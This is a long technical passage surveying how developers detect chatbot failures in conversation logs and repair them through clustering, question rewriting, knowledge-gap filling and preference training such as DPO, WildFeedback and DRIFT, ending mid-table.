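The user's previous message helped more, at least for methods that look for unusual messages. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got one, and typed "SHORTER". That word contains little information by itself, but it stands out against the longer request before it. Dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect when the detector had the earlier message averaged 10 words, while those that stood out with or without it averaged 28.

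### Abandonment

Some users react to a bad reply by leaving. An appendix to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists three signs of abandonment: the user has an unmet goal, the last reply does not fully address it, and the user sends no further message. Only the third is easy for a program to detect, and users who got what they wanted also stop writing. Somebody has to judge the last reply to tell the two cases apart. A developer who treats every silent ending the same way will either flag many successes as failures or miss the users who gave up and sought help elsewhere.

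Users may also stay silent because they believe a wrong answer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They then replaced the chatbots' replies, which dated from around 2024, with replies from three current models. Far fewer replies failed, but the vast majority of the failures were still invisible. The users never saw the newer replies, so classing these failures as invisible depends on an assumption about how they would have reacted.

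### A second model as judge

A second language model can read a conversation and assess whether the reply met the request, so it can catch failures that the user's behaviour does not reveal. It will miss some errors, and it may misjudge what the user wanted.

How well model judges agree with people varies a lot. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model rated users' satisfaction with coding conversations from 1 to 5, and manual reviews matched its ratings in over 87% of cases. The reviewers relied partly on clues such as thanks and complaints, so this result is weaker evidence about conversations without such clues. Agreement can be poor even between people. In Hicke and Tomlinson's sample of chatbot conversations, two annotators agreed only 62% of the time on whether the user's task had been completed.

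In September 2026 Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users supply information a judge may lack. They started with 500 difficult requests, mainly in programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model created 2,000 faulty versions of the answers by introducing four kinds of fault, such as swapping cause and effect. In one, a database command for deleting inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted every user.

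Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the fault and once without it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 replies from real chats, using what the users had written as the feedback.

Finally, a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not.

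| Faults and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives Qwen's results on planted faults as 49.2% and 80.8%, but feedback helped greatly in both sets of figures. The judge could also declare a tie, so the 34% does not mean that it preferred the faulty reply in every other case.

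The researchers' explanation is that models have trouble judging what they cannot fix. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions. Gemini picked the fixed revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same fault without feedback, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

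The paper's title is too strong. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted faults without help from a user, so models can detect many faults on their own. The results from real chats are less reliable than those from planted faults. A model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's feedback, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted faults). That check also favours revisions written with access to the feedback. The results from planted faults still support the narrower conclusion that a user's correction can expose errors a capable judge would miss.

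Gemini 3 Flash fixed more of the planted faults when the feedback was more specific. It fixed 95.6% when the feedback explained the solution, 92.8% when it described only the problem, and 89.7% when it indicated only that something was wrong.

### How many flags are real

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 500 of a service's 10,000 conversations, or 5%, are failures. A detector that finds 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500 conversations will flag 400 failures and 950 false alarms. About 30% of the 1,350 flagged conversations that staff receive are real failures.

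The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 30% |
| Detector finds every failure | 500 | 950 | 1,450 | 34% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 2% | 400 | 190 | 590 | 68% |
| Failures fall to 2.5% | 200 | 975 | 1,175 | 17% |

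Staff who have to read the flagged conversations benefit much more from fewer false alarms than from finding the last hundred failures. In the bottom row, the developers have halved the number of failures, but the number of flags has fallen by only 13% because five out of six flags are now false alarms. The flag count therefore understates their progress.

Staff could run a second check on the 1,350 flagged conversations. If it were as accurate as the first detector and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep 320 real failures and 95 false alarms. More than three-quarters of the remaining flags would then be real, though the two checks together would have missed 180 of the original 500 failures. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms.

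Staff can look for failures the detector missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations, much as the crowdworkers did with unrated replies in 2023. In the starting case, the 8,650 unflagged conversations include 100 failures, so staff would read about 87 conversations, on average, for each failure they found.

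## Using logged failures to add answers without retraining

After separating real failures from false alarms, staff can make many repairs without changing the model's weights. A developer can add a document, write a new reply, or have software reword a request before the system tries to answer it.

In a small service, one person can review the log by hand. McNeal and Newyear (2013), in *Streamlining Information Services Using Chatbots*, describe how librarians can maintain chatbots written in AIML, a markup language that pairs patterns of words with replies. They recommend reading every conversation while a chatbot is new, which also lets the librarian work out what percentage of its replies are correct. Later, the librarian can check only the messages that matched the wildcard, a pattern that catches anything without a programmed reply. Many of these are gibberish or typing errors, but some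 are real questions.

The logs also show where librarians and users use different words. Librarians may think of "downloadables" or "digital media", because they want to include audiobooks and films, while many users just ask for "e-books". The fix is to add a pattern that matches the users' word and leads to the existing reply, much like the synonyms in the 1984 mail program.

A librarian who reads only the wildcard list will miss questions that matched the wrong pattern. Pandorabots, the software in McNeal and Newyear's examples, can also list every question that led to a particular reply. Someone checking the list for the reply about loan periods would find Marta's question about Portugal.

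### Grouping similar requests

A large commercial chatbot can receive more than 100,000 requests a day and recognise between 40% and 80% of them, which leaves at least 20,000 unrecognised requests for somebody to read. *Gaining Insights into Unrecognized User Utterances in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Rabinovich, Vetzler and colleagues, 2022) presents the method IBM uses to reduce these requests to a list of topics. The method starts with the requests whose confidence scores fell below the chatbot's threshold. Software cleans the text (the paper does not explain how), groups similar requests into clusters, picks a few examples from each cluster and names it.

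K-means, the usual clustering algorithm, needs to know the number of clusters in advance and puts every request into one of them. Neither suits a log of failures, where nobody knows how many topics there are and many requests resemble nothing else. IBM's version, radius-based clustering, works like this:

1. A sentence encoder, which is a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, turns each request into a list of numbers called a vector.
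2. The algorithm goes through the requests in random order and compares each one with the average vector of every existing cluster.
3. If the most similar cluster exceeds a minimum similarity, the request joins it and the algorithm recalculates that cluster's average. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
4. The algorithm goes through the requests again and moves any that now fit better elsewhere, until nothing changes or it reaches a set number of rounds.
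5. It sets aside clusters below a minimum size as outliers.

Suppose the library sets the minimum similarity at 0.7 and the minimum cluster size at two. "Can I take the e-reader to Portugal" starts a cluster. "Are e-readers allowed abroad" has a similarity of 0.78 to it and joins. "How late r u open sat" has a similarity of only 0.1 and starts a second cluster, and "asdfgh" starts a third. If nothing else joins the second and third clusters, staff see one topic and two outliers. A higher minimum similarity would split the e-reader questions into finer topics, while a lower one might mix them with questions about e-reader chargers. Staff can also merge clusters that are close together by running the algorithm again on the clusters' averages.

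The algorithm clustered questions sent to a Covid-19 chatbot, putting 28 about the difference between Covid and flu in one cluster and 17 about Covid in pregnancy in another. It grouped 85,000 requests in 82 seconds.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested whether the algorithm could recover known intents from the example phrasings that developers had written or collected for them. They used three public datasets and three from commercial chatbots, and compared the algorithm with HDBSCAN, an existing algorithm that also tolerates outliers. They scored both with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the human grouping exactly and about 0 when they match it no better than chance. The table gives each algorithm's best score on each dataset and the share of requests that it put into any cluster.

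| Dataset | Intents | Requests | IBM's algorithm | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu (public) | 46 | 20,849 | 0.74 (12% grouped) | 0.42 (13%) |
| Larson (public) | 150 | 22,500 | 0.89 (16%) | 0.69 (33%) |
| Tepper (public) | 57 | 844 | 0.73 (80%) | 0.69 (58%) |
| Telecom | 167 | 6,364 | 0.63 (25%) | 0.00 (83–98%) |
| Finance | 142 | 2,301 | 0.56 (74%) | 0.49 (36%) |
| Retail | 103 | 1,714 | 0.37 (80%) | 0.38 (50%) |

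The scores ignore outliers, so the 0.74 on the first dataset describes only 12% of its requests. The minimum cluster size explains some of the low shares. Every intent in the Larson dataset has exactly 150 examples, and the researchers set the minimum to 150, so a cluster containing 149 examples of one intent and nothing else would count as outliers. IBM's algorithm also had four configurations to HDBSCAN's two, which gave it more chances at a high best score, but it clearly did better on the telecom data, where HDBSCAN put nearly everything into a single cluster. Real failure logs are probably messier than any of these datasets because they contain requests no developer anticipated.

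### Examples and names for each cluster

Staff cannot read a cluster of several hundred requests, so the software shows them a few. The most common requests are often near copies of each other, and a random choice may omit the most common one. Rabinovich and colleagues use a determinantal point process, a way of sampling that favours sets whose members are both frequent and different from each other. The probability of choosing a set $A$ is

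$$P(A) \propto \det(K_A)$$

where $K_A$ is a table of the similarities between the requests in the set, scaled by how often users sent each one. If users sent two requests $a$ and $b$ times and their similarity is $s$, and the scaling uses the plain counts, the determinant is $a^2b^2(1-s^2)$. Take "is covid the same as the flu?", which four users sent. Pairing it with a near copy that one user sent, at a similarity of 0.95, gives 1.56. Pairing it with "covid vs flu vs sars", at an assumed similarity of 0.5, gives 12, so the sampler is nearly eight times as likely to choose that pair.

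Three annotators compared sets of three examples from each of 50 clusters of real unrecognised requests. A majority agreed on the best set for 47 clusters, and in 37 of those they preferred this method's set to random examples or the three most frequent requests.

The software names each cluster with its most distinctive phrase of one to three words, meaning one that is frequent in that cluster and rare in the others. A method based on a language model produced names about as close to the ones people gave, so Rabinovich and colleagues kept the phrase method, which was faster. They did not test whether chatbots improved after staff used the clusters.

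### Deciding what each cluster needs

A cluster shows what people asked, but somebody has to find out why the system failed. In the library, the staff member might reach these decisions:

| Topic of the cluster | What the staff member finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Taking e-readers abroad | No page mentions travel | Add two sentences to the help page |
| Cancelling a reservation | The assistant can explain the rules but cannot cancel anything | Create an intent that starts the cancellation |
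| Saturday opening hours | The page is right, but the assistant gives the main branch's hours to everyone | Change its instructions so that it asks which branch |
| Doses of painkillers | The library should not advise on this | Write a refusal that gives the number of a health line |

Tilde's *Unrecognized question processing* describes the options for handling unrecognized questions in one commercial product. A trainer can add explanatory text to a knowledge file, add the user's question as an example of an existing intent, or create a new intent with at least five examples and a response. Users don't see any of these changes until the trainer publishes them.

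The list of failures can help staff diagnose why a question went unanswered. Adobe's help page *Unanswered questions* describes a list in which each entry gives the question in the user's words, a tidied version that groups near duplicates, the date, and links to the documents that the chatbot retrieved but rated insufficient. If the library's travel page exists but is not among those documents, the search failed, and writing a second travel page would be a poor fix. If the right page is there, the staff member can open it and check whether it contains the answer.

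This list contains only questions for which the chatbot found no answer, so it leaves out questions it answered with a guess. Adobe's *Unanswered Questions*, the help page for a different chatbot product, describes a list that can also include replies visitors marked "not helpful", which catches some of the guesses. Staff using Adobe's product write an approved response, and the product adds it to a library of responses.

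Staff also have to decide which gaps to fill first. HeiChat's *AI Knowledge Gap Detection* (2026) describes a product that checks after every conversation whether the assistant had enough knowledge, and counts how many times each gap has occurred. *Content gap*, a page by the chatbot vendor Biel.ai, recommends weighing frequency against the importance of the topic and the effort needed to fill the gap. A question about a fire exit, for example, is important enough to answer even if only one person has asked it.

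### Rewriting questions that got no answer

Sometimes the system already has the answer and the user's wording prevents it from finding it. Rewriting the question can then help without any new document. Faustini, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Unanswered Questions through Semantic Reformulations in Spoken QA*, compared answered and unanswered questions from a leading voice assistant, 10 million in all. Longer and more specific questions were less likely to get an answer. The researchers identified seven causes of failure that rewriting might overcome:

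| Cause | What the user asked | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and self-corrections | "does strawberries no i mean blueberries grow on top of tree" | "do blueberries grow on trees" |
| Colloquial wording | "how to store honey so it doesn't get weird" | "how to keep honey fresh" |
| Complicated sentence | Whether to throw out a hamburger patty after four days in the fridge | "how long can hamburger patty be refrigerated" |
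| Yes-or-no form | "Do box turtles live in Japan?" | "Where do box turtles live?" |
| False assumption | "was winston churchill's mother an american nurse" | "who was winston churchill's mother" |
| Too specific | "what is the maximum salary of a plumber in san francisco" | "what is the income of a plumber in california" |
| Irrelevant detail | Whether a dog that was playing in the park and ate a rat is safe | "what happens if a dog eats a rat" |

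Amazon does not disclose how common each cause is. The analysis also leaves out questions that the assistant misheard.

The researchers trained a small language model to rewrite questions in three ways. Repair fixes slips and colloquial wording. Root transformation turns the question into one that starts with a word such as "who" or "where", and generalisation drops details or replaces them with broader terms. Both of these also include repair. The researchers applied the three operations to a million unanswered questions and sent the rewritten questions back to the same question-answering system. Human annotators judged a smaller sample of the answers against the original questions.

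| Operation | Questions that now got an answer | Answers that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9.4% | 26% |
| Root transformation | 13.2% | 36% |
| Generalisation | 14.3% | 29% |
| Root transformation, then generalisation | 17.9% | 26% |
| Success with any operation | 24.2% | not reported |

The paper's headline figure of 24% depends on trying every operation on every question, which would be too slow for live use. Amazon deployed only root transformation. Based on the offline figures, this would answer about 13 of every 100 unanswered questions, and roughly five of those answers would be irrelevant. Faustini and colleagues call root transformation the best single operation, although generalisation did better on both measures in their table. They report that ratings from some of the users who received these answers matched or exceeded the offline results, but they give no live figures.

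Generalising a question can also change what its answer means. In the paper's example, "Do poisonous pythons live in Miami?" becomes "Do snakes live in Florida?", and a plain "yes" to the second would mislead someone who asked the first. Questions answered this way drop off the list of unanswered questions, as wrongly answered ones do when a developer lowers the confidence threshold.

### Learning rewrites from users

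Users often correct their own failed requests. When Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and cannot find an artist by that name, some people give up, some ask for pop music, and others try again until Alexa hears "play imagine dragons". *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used these successful attempts to help later users with the same problem.

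They took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. A session counted as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa with a command such as "stop", or left after Alexa failed to handle the request. Every other session counted as a success, including any in which the user accepted the wrong song.

The researchers then built a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current one. Here the steps are requests, and every session finally reaches one of two end states, success or failure. An invented example with three requests shows how it works:

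| Current request | Next: B | Next: C | Ends in success | Ends in failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "play maj and dragons" | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| B: "play magic dragons" | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| C: "play imagine dragons" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

A user who starts at A can reach C directly, with a probability of 0.40, or through B, with a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, for a total of 0.55. Since C succeeds 90% of the time, the score for rewriting A as C is 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495. A on its own never succeeds, so Alexa should replace it with C. The same calculation gives 0.45 for rewriting B as C. No other request improves on C's 90% success rate, so Alexa leaves C unchanged.

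For any number of requests, put the probabilities of moving from one request to another in a matrix $Q$. The score for rewriting request $s$ as request $t$ is

$$P(\text{success} \mid t) \times \left[(I-Q)^{-1}\right]_{s,t}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the routes of every length from $s$ to $t$. Amazon's matrix had about a million rows, so the researchers calculated an approximation that followed routes of up to five steps. They also combined requests that Alexa interpreted in the same way, so different phrasings of one request could share their evidence.

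The system recalculated the rewrites every day and stored them in a table. When a user's words matched an entry, Alexa substituted the rewrite without asking, because a confirmation question would itself be a nuisance. A separate check removed rewrites that did significantly worse than the original wording.

Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. A more conventional neural model, trained on pairs of failed and successful requests, was 55.2% accurate on the same requests. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, Amazon found over 30% fewer defective interactions with rewriting than without it. Three months after release, rewrites that significantly improved the experience outnumbered those that worsened it by 11.8 to 1. The live comparison is much stronger evidence than the rerun at White Plains, because both groups used Alexa during the same period. But Amazon used another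 model, rather than users' judgments, to identify defective interactions, so errors the model could not detect would not affect the result.

The bad rewrites show what can go wrong when a system learns from users who settle for a substitute. Alexa learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request had often failed for a time, so users asked for something similar instead. The chain recorded a success, although those users had given up on what they wanted. Someone who asked for the fifth album once it was available could then get the fourth.

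### When rewriting distorts the log

Once Alexa starts rewriting requests, the log no longer shows what would have happened without the rewrites. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can lead Alexa to repeatedly learn and drop the same rewrite. Suppose Alexa learns to turn the misheard request "play theme" into "play team by lorde". Users get their song and stop rewording the request, so the log records "play theme" as successful. The system then treats the rewrite as unnecessary and drops it. The request fails again, users go back to rewording it, and the system relearns the rewrite.

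Developers could avoid this by recording each rewrite as a step the user took, but then bad rewrites do more damage. If Alexa rewrites "play la da dee", which had worked, as "play lady", users have to repeat themselves, and the original request appears to have failed.

The solution keeps requests and rewrites separate in the chain. For each rewrite, the system estimates the probability that rewriting works better than leaving the request alone, and weights the rewrite accordingly. It also reduces the weight if the user follows the rewrite with a similar-sounding request, which suggests that the rewrite failed. In a live test of nearly six weeks in six languages, defects fell by between 22.7% (German) and 31.2% (French) compared with the earlier model. Rare requests remain difficult because there is too little evidence about them. A popular rewrite that suddenly stops working can also persist,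 because it takes many failures to outweigh its many past successes.

### Repairs in retrieval-based assistants

Assistants that search documents now routinely rewrite users' questions. NVIDIA's internal assistant writes several versions of each question and searches with all of them. Rewriting can introduce errors, such as the misreading of the acronym RESS. To correct such errors, the developers fine-tuned the rewriting model. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* reports a 3.7% gain in accuracy, but this was measured on synthetic questions generated from the failures, not on new questions from staff.

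Newer methods use a language model to identify what is missing. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a judge model decides whether the documents retrieved so far are enough to answer the question reliably, and lists the missing facts if they are not. It must answer "not sufficient" when the documents lack those facts, even if it could answer from its training. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes an audit in which a model rephrases an unanswered question in several ways, searches again, and checks whether any document adds something relevant. If one does, the collection already contained the information and the original search missed it.

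Developers can also try to prevent such misses. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes a method that estimates which names and terms a search system is likely to overlook, then stores an expanded version of the document beside the original. If the library's page used only the brand name of its e-reader, the expanded version might add "(a device for reading e-books)" after the name.

Language models now draft the missing documents too. *A scalable LLM approach to enhancing chatbot knowledge with user-generated content* (Luo, Jia and Xie, 2025) describes how DoorDash, a delivery company, starts with chats that its support chatbot passed to a human agent. Software clusters summaries of these chats much as IBM's algorithm does, and a language model separates requests for information from problems that require action. For the information requests, it drafts an article based on how human agents resolved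 similar cases. Specialists then check the draft for policy errors, exceptions and personal details. Early drafts were vague and left out conditions, such as rules that depend on the type of order, so the team gave the model more transcripts and clearer instructions.

In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), support agents at Airbnb flagged information that they needed and the assistant had not supplied. Reviewers compared these flags with what the agents had told customers. Agreement was 76.5% when agents flagged gaps during the conversation and 63.9% when they did so afterwards, probably because by then they had forgotten some of what they had looked up.

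### Whether filling gaps improves the answers

Vendors often promise that filling logged gaps improves a system's answers. Biel.ai's *See the questions your docs can't answer* advises customers to work down the list of gaps for a month, claiming that closing the most frequent one raises the answer rate more than ten small edits elsewhere. This is plausible, since some repairs to the 1984 mail program helped much more than others, but the claim comes from a sales page and is not a measured result. Airbnb measured better retrieval and more helpful replies, but its developers had retrained the models on several kinds of feedback, so the results do not show how much the missing information contributed.

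Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether it matters which gaps a developer fills. They started with 387 articles from Singapore's national mental health website and 978 posts from its forum, and sorted both into 368 subtopics. Half of each subtopic's score measured how poorly the existing articles served the posts about it. The other half measured coverage:

$$\text{Gap}(t) = \frac{\log(1 + f(t))}{\max_w \log(1 + f(w))} \cdot \left[\log\left(\frac{D + 1}{d(t) + 1}\right)\right]^{1.5}$$

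Here $f(t)$ is the number of posts about subtopic $t$, $d(t)$ is the number of articles about it, and $D$ is the total number of articles. The first factor rises with demand, and the second falls as articles accumulate. If a subtopic has 20 posts and the most popular subtopic has 50, the score is about 9.4 with one article and 3.1 with 30 articles.

The researchers then added articles, mostly written by a language model, either in proportion to these scores or at random. They tested the collections on forum posts they had set aside, aiming for about 95% of the performance of a collection of 8,027 articles. With a search method that first rewrote the question, they needed 162 extra articles chosen by the scores or 898 chosen at random. With the simplest search method, they needed 1,230 chosen by the scores or 2,954 chosen at random.

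Some of that advantage may have come from choosing higher-rated articles rather than from filling gaps. Within each subtopic, the researchers chose the articles that GPT-4o-mini had rated most useful, while the random collections included both good and bad articles. The same model then graded the results using the same criteria. A fairer comparison would have used the highest-rated articles for both collections.

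DoorDash has the most direct live evidence. It gave some users a chatbot with the new articles and others a chatbot without them. In high-traffic clusters, the chatbot with the articles passed 43% of chats to a human agent, compared with 78% for the chatbot without them. The articles seem to have greatly reduced transfers for common questions, though Luo and colleagues present these clusters as an example and give no figure for all chats. Fewer transfers also do not prove that customers got the right answer, and they do not report how often the chatbot's new answers were correct.

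## Training a model on users' reactions

Some faults, such as overlooking half of a request, recur across topics. Developers can retrain the model to correct these faults, using users' objections in the log to find replies it should learn to avoid.

Researchers were training chatbots on users' reactions well before ChatGPT. In 2019 Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its user was. It kept the satisfying exchanges as training examples and asked for feedback when the user seemed unhappy. Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the public in 2022 and trained a successor on users' conversations and feedback. Some of those users were trying to provoke toxic replies, so the researchers had to work out whose feedback to ignore.

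### Turning a complaint into a training pair

Suppose Tom asks the library's assistant to summarise a novel for his book club without giving away the ending. The summary gives away the ending, and Tom types "you just told us how it ends". A typical method turns this into a training example in five steps:

1. A detector flags Tom's second message as an objection.
2. Software saves everything before the faulty reply as the prompt. Here that is just Tom's request.
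3. A language model reads the objection and writes a new summary that leaves out the ending.
4. Software stores the new summary as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one.
5. Preference training makes the preferred reply more likely, and the rejected one less likely, in answer to the original prompt.

The prompt in step 5 does not include Tom's objection, so the model has to learn to leave out the ending before anyone complains.

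The most common method for step 5 is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, give a formula for the loss that can be written in two parts:

$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y^+) - \log r(y^-)]\big)\Big]$$

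- $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected reply.
- $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that training does not change.
- $r(y)$ is the ratio of the two, or how many times as likely reply $y$ has become since training began.
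- $\beta$ sets how much a given change in these probabilities counts.
- $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs.

The probability of any whole summary is tiny because it is the product of the probabilities of all its words. The loss depends only on the ratios, which are easier to handle. The table shows the calculation for Tom's pair with $\beta = 0.1$.

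| Stage | Preferred reply's probability | Rejected reply's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.693 |
| After useful training | 4 times as high | Half as high | 0.595 |
| After training in the wrong direction | Half as high | 4 times as high | 0.803 |
| After both replies become rarer | Half as high | One-sixteenth as high | 0.595 |

In the second row, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (\log 4 - \log 0.5) = 0.208$, so $\sigma(0.208) = 0.552$ and $-\log 0.552 = 0.595$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.303. Training with a larger $\beta$ can therefore settle while the model is still close to the reference.

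The loss measures only the gap between the two replies, so it can fall while the good summary becomes less likely, as the last row shows. To guard against this, developers often add ordinary training on the preferred replies, which directly raises their probability.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues tested how much of this process depends on what users write. They began by reading conversations from WildChat and LMSYS and labelling every user message after the first. In WildChat, feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, it appeared in 43 of the 74 second messages and in 24 of the 25 from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS figures are probably too high, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in those conversations. Most of the feedback in both was negative.

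A complaint may also reflect a poor request. Liu and colleagues used a separate method to score requests on how specific, complex and realistic they were. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.31 and those that led to complaints averaged 0.23. Requests that led to praise scored lowest, at 0.18, partly because many were attempts to get harmful material. In WildChat, the three averages were almost the same, between 0.31 and 0.33.

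The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints. They produced one set of rewrites from the original request alone and another from the request, the faulty reply and the user's complaint. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the rewrites, using 20,000 conversations for each version. As a control, they did the same with rewrites of randomly chosen replies.

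They also tried KTO, a training method that needs no paired or rewritten replies. It makes praised replies more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely.

GPT-4 graded the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, averaging 92 tokens (words or parts of words). WildBench uses real requests from WildChat, which average 499 tokens and tend to be harder. The table shows the scores of the models trained on WildChat. Higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

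| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Rewrites of random replies | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Rewrites of criticised replies, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites of criticised replies, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

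Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the long ones. Vicuna scored worse on WildBench than it had without training. The LMSYS data gave similar results, except that the complaint made no difference to Mistral on MT-Bench.

The biggest gains came from training on a better model's rewrites. Mistral's WildBench score rose by 75 points when the replies to be rewritten were picked at random, so the developers did not need users' complaints to choose which replies to improve.

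Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the split. Training on specific complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or it may teach the model to guess at wishes the user has not expressed. If a user asks for a chart and then for a label on the vertical axis, a model trained on the corrected chart learns to add labels unprompted. This helps when a request is vague, but WildBench requests usually spell out what the user wants, so additions can get in the way.

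Don-Yehiya and colleagues later offered a third explanation, that automated judges undervalue corrections. In the planted-fault experiment of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Gemini 3 Flash made more repairs when it had feedback. The judge still preferred the revisions made without feedback 37.8% of the time and those made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and the rest were ties.

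Liu and colleagues had found something similar when they used a scoring model to compare the two kinds of rewrite from LMSYS. The rewrite that used the complaint scored higher in 19% of cases when the complaint was left out of the model's input, and in 48% when it was included. So judges' scores do leave out some of what users wanted. But GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench and WildBench with the same instructions, and a general bias against corrected replies would not easily explain why the complaints raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on the other.

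### Training on pairs from WildChat

*WildFeedback* applies the five-step method on a large scale. GPT-4 flagged complaints in WildChat and summarised what each user seemed to prefer, such as concise and direct answers. It then wrote a new reply based on that summary, with an added instruction to be safe in case the user had wanted something harmful. This produced 20,281 preference pairs.

The researchers trained three small open models on the pairs, first with ordinary training on the preferred replies and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of requests. GPT-4 wrote two replies to each of 20,000 requests in it and picked the one it rated better, with no users involved. The table shows how often each model's replies beat a fixed opponent's on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges. The percentages correct for GPT-4's bias toward long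 answers.

| Model | Untrained | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

The paper states that WildFeedback consistently beat UltraFeedback, but Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback on this test. Most of the gain also appeared without user feedback. Phi 3 improved by 8.2 points with UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's own choices, and by 10.6 points with WildFeedback, which uses users' complaints.

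In a second version, each small model wrote both replies itself, and the preferred one was meant to follow the summary of the user's wishes. WildFeedback then won on AlpacaEval for all three models, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But the small models followed the users' wishes in only about half of their preferred replies, compared with over 70% for GPT-4, and the researchers had to discard the failures.

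WildFeedback's advantage was clearer on held-out conversations in which users had complained. LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8%. The win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4, the judge, received the user's preferences as a checklist. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human annotators 57% of the time, not far below the annotators' 63% agreement with each other.

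### DRIFT and the value of real complaints

DRIFT uses the reply a user complained about as the rejected reply, and has the model being trained, rather than a stronger model, write the preferred one. After each round of training, the improved model writes new preferred replies, while the rejected ones stay the same.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that using a bad reply from the log prevents a problem in methods where a model writes both replies. As the model improves, its two replies become more alike, which leaves less for DPO to learn from because it trains on the difference between them. A bad reply from the log stays bad as the model improves, so the two replies remain different.

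The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 using about 11,000 complaints that the WildFeedback team had labelled. Both models began with a short round of training on 491 conversations in which a user complained about one reply and was satisfied with the next. The researchers compared DRIFT with two other methods that also train in rounds. SPIN treats praised replies from the log as preferred and the model's own replies as rejected. In iterative DPO, the model generates both the preferred and the rejected reply, and is given the complaint only when generating the preferred one. The table gives WildBench scores after two rounds.

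| Training | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 |
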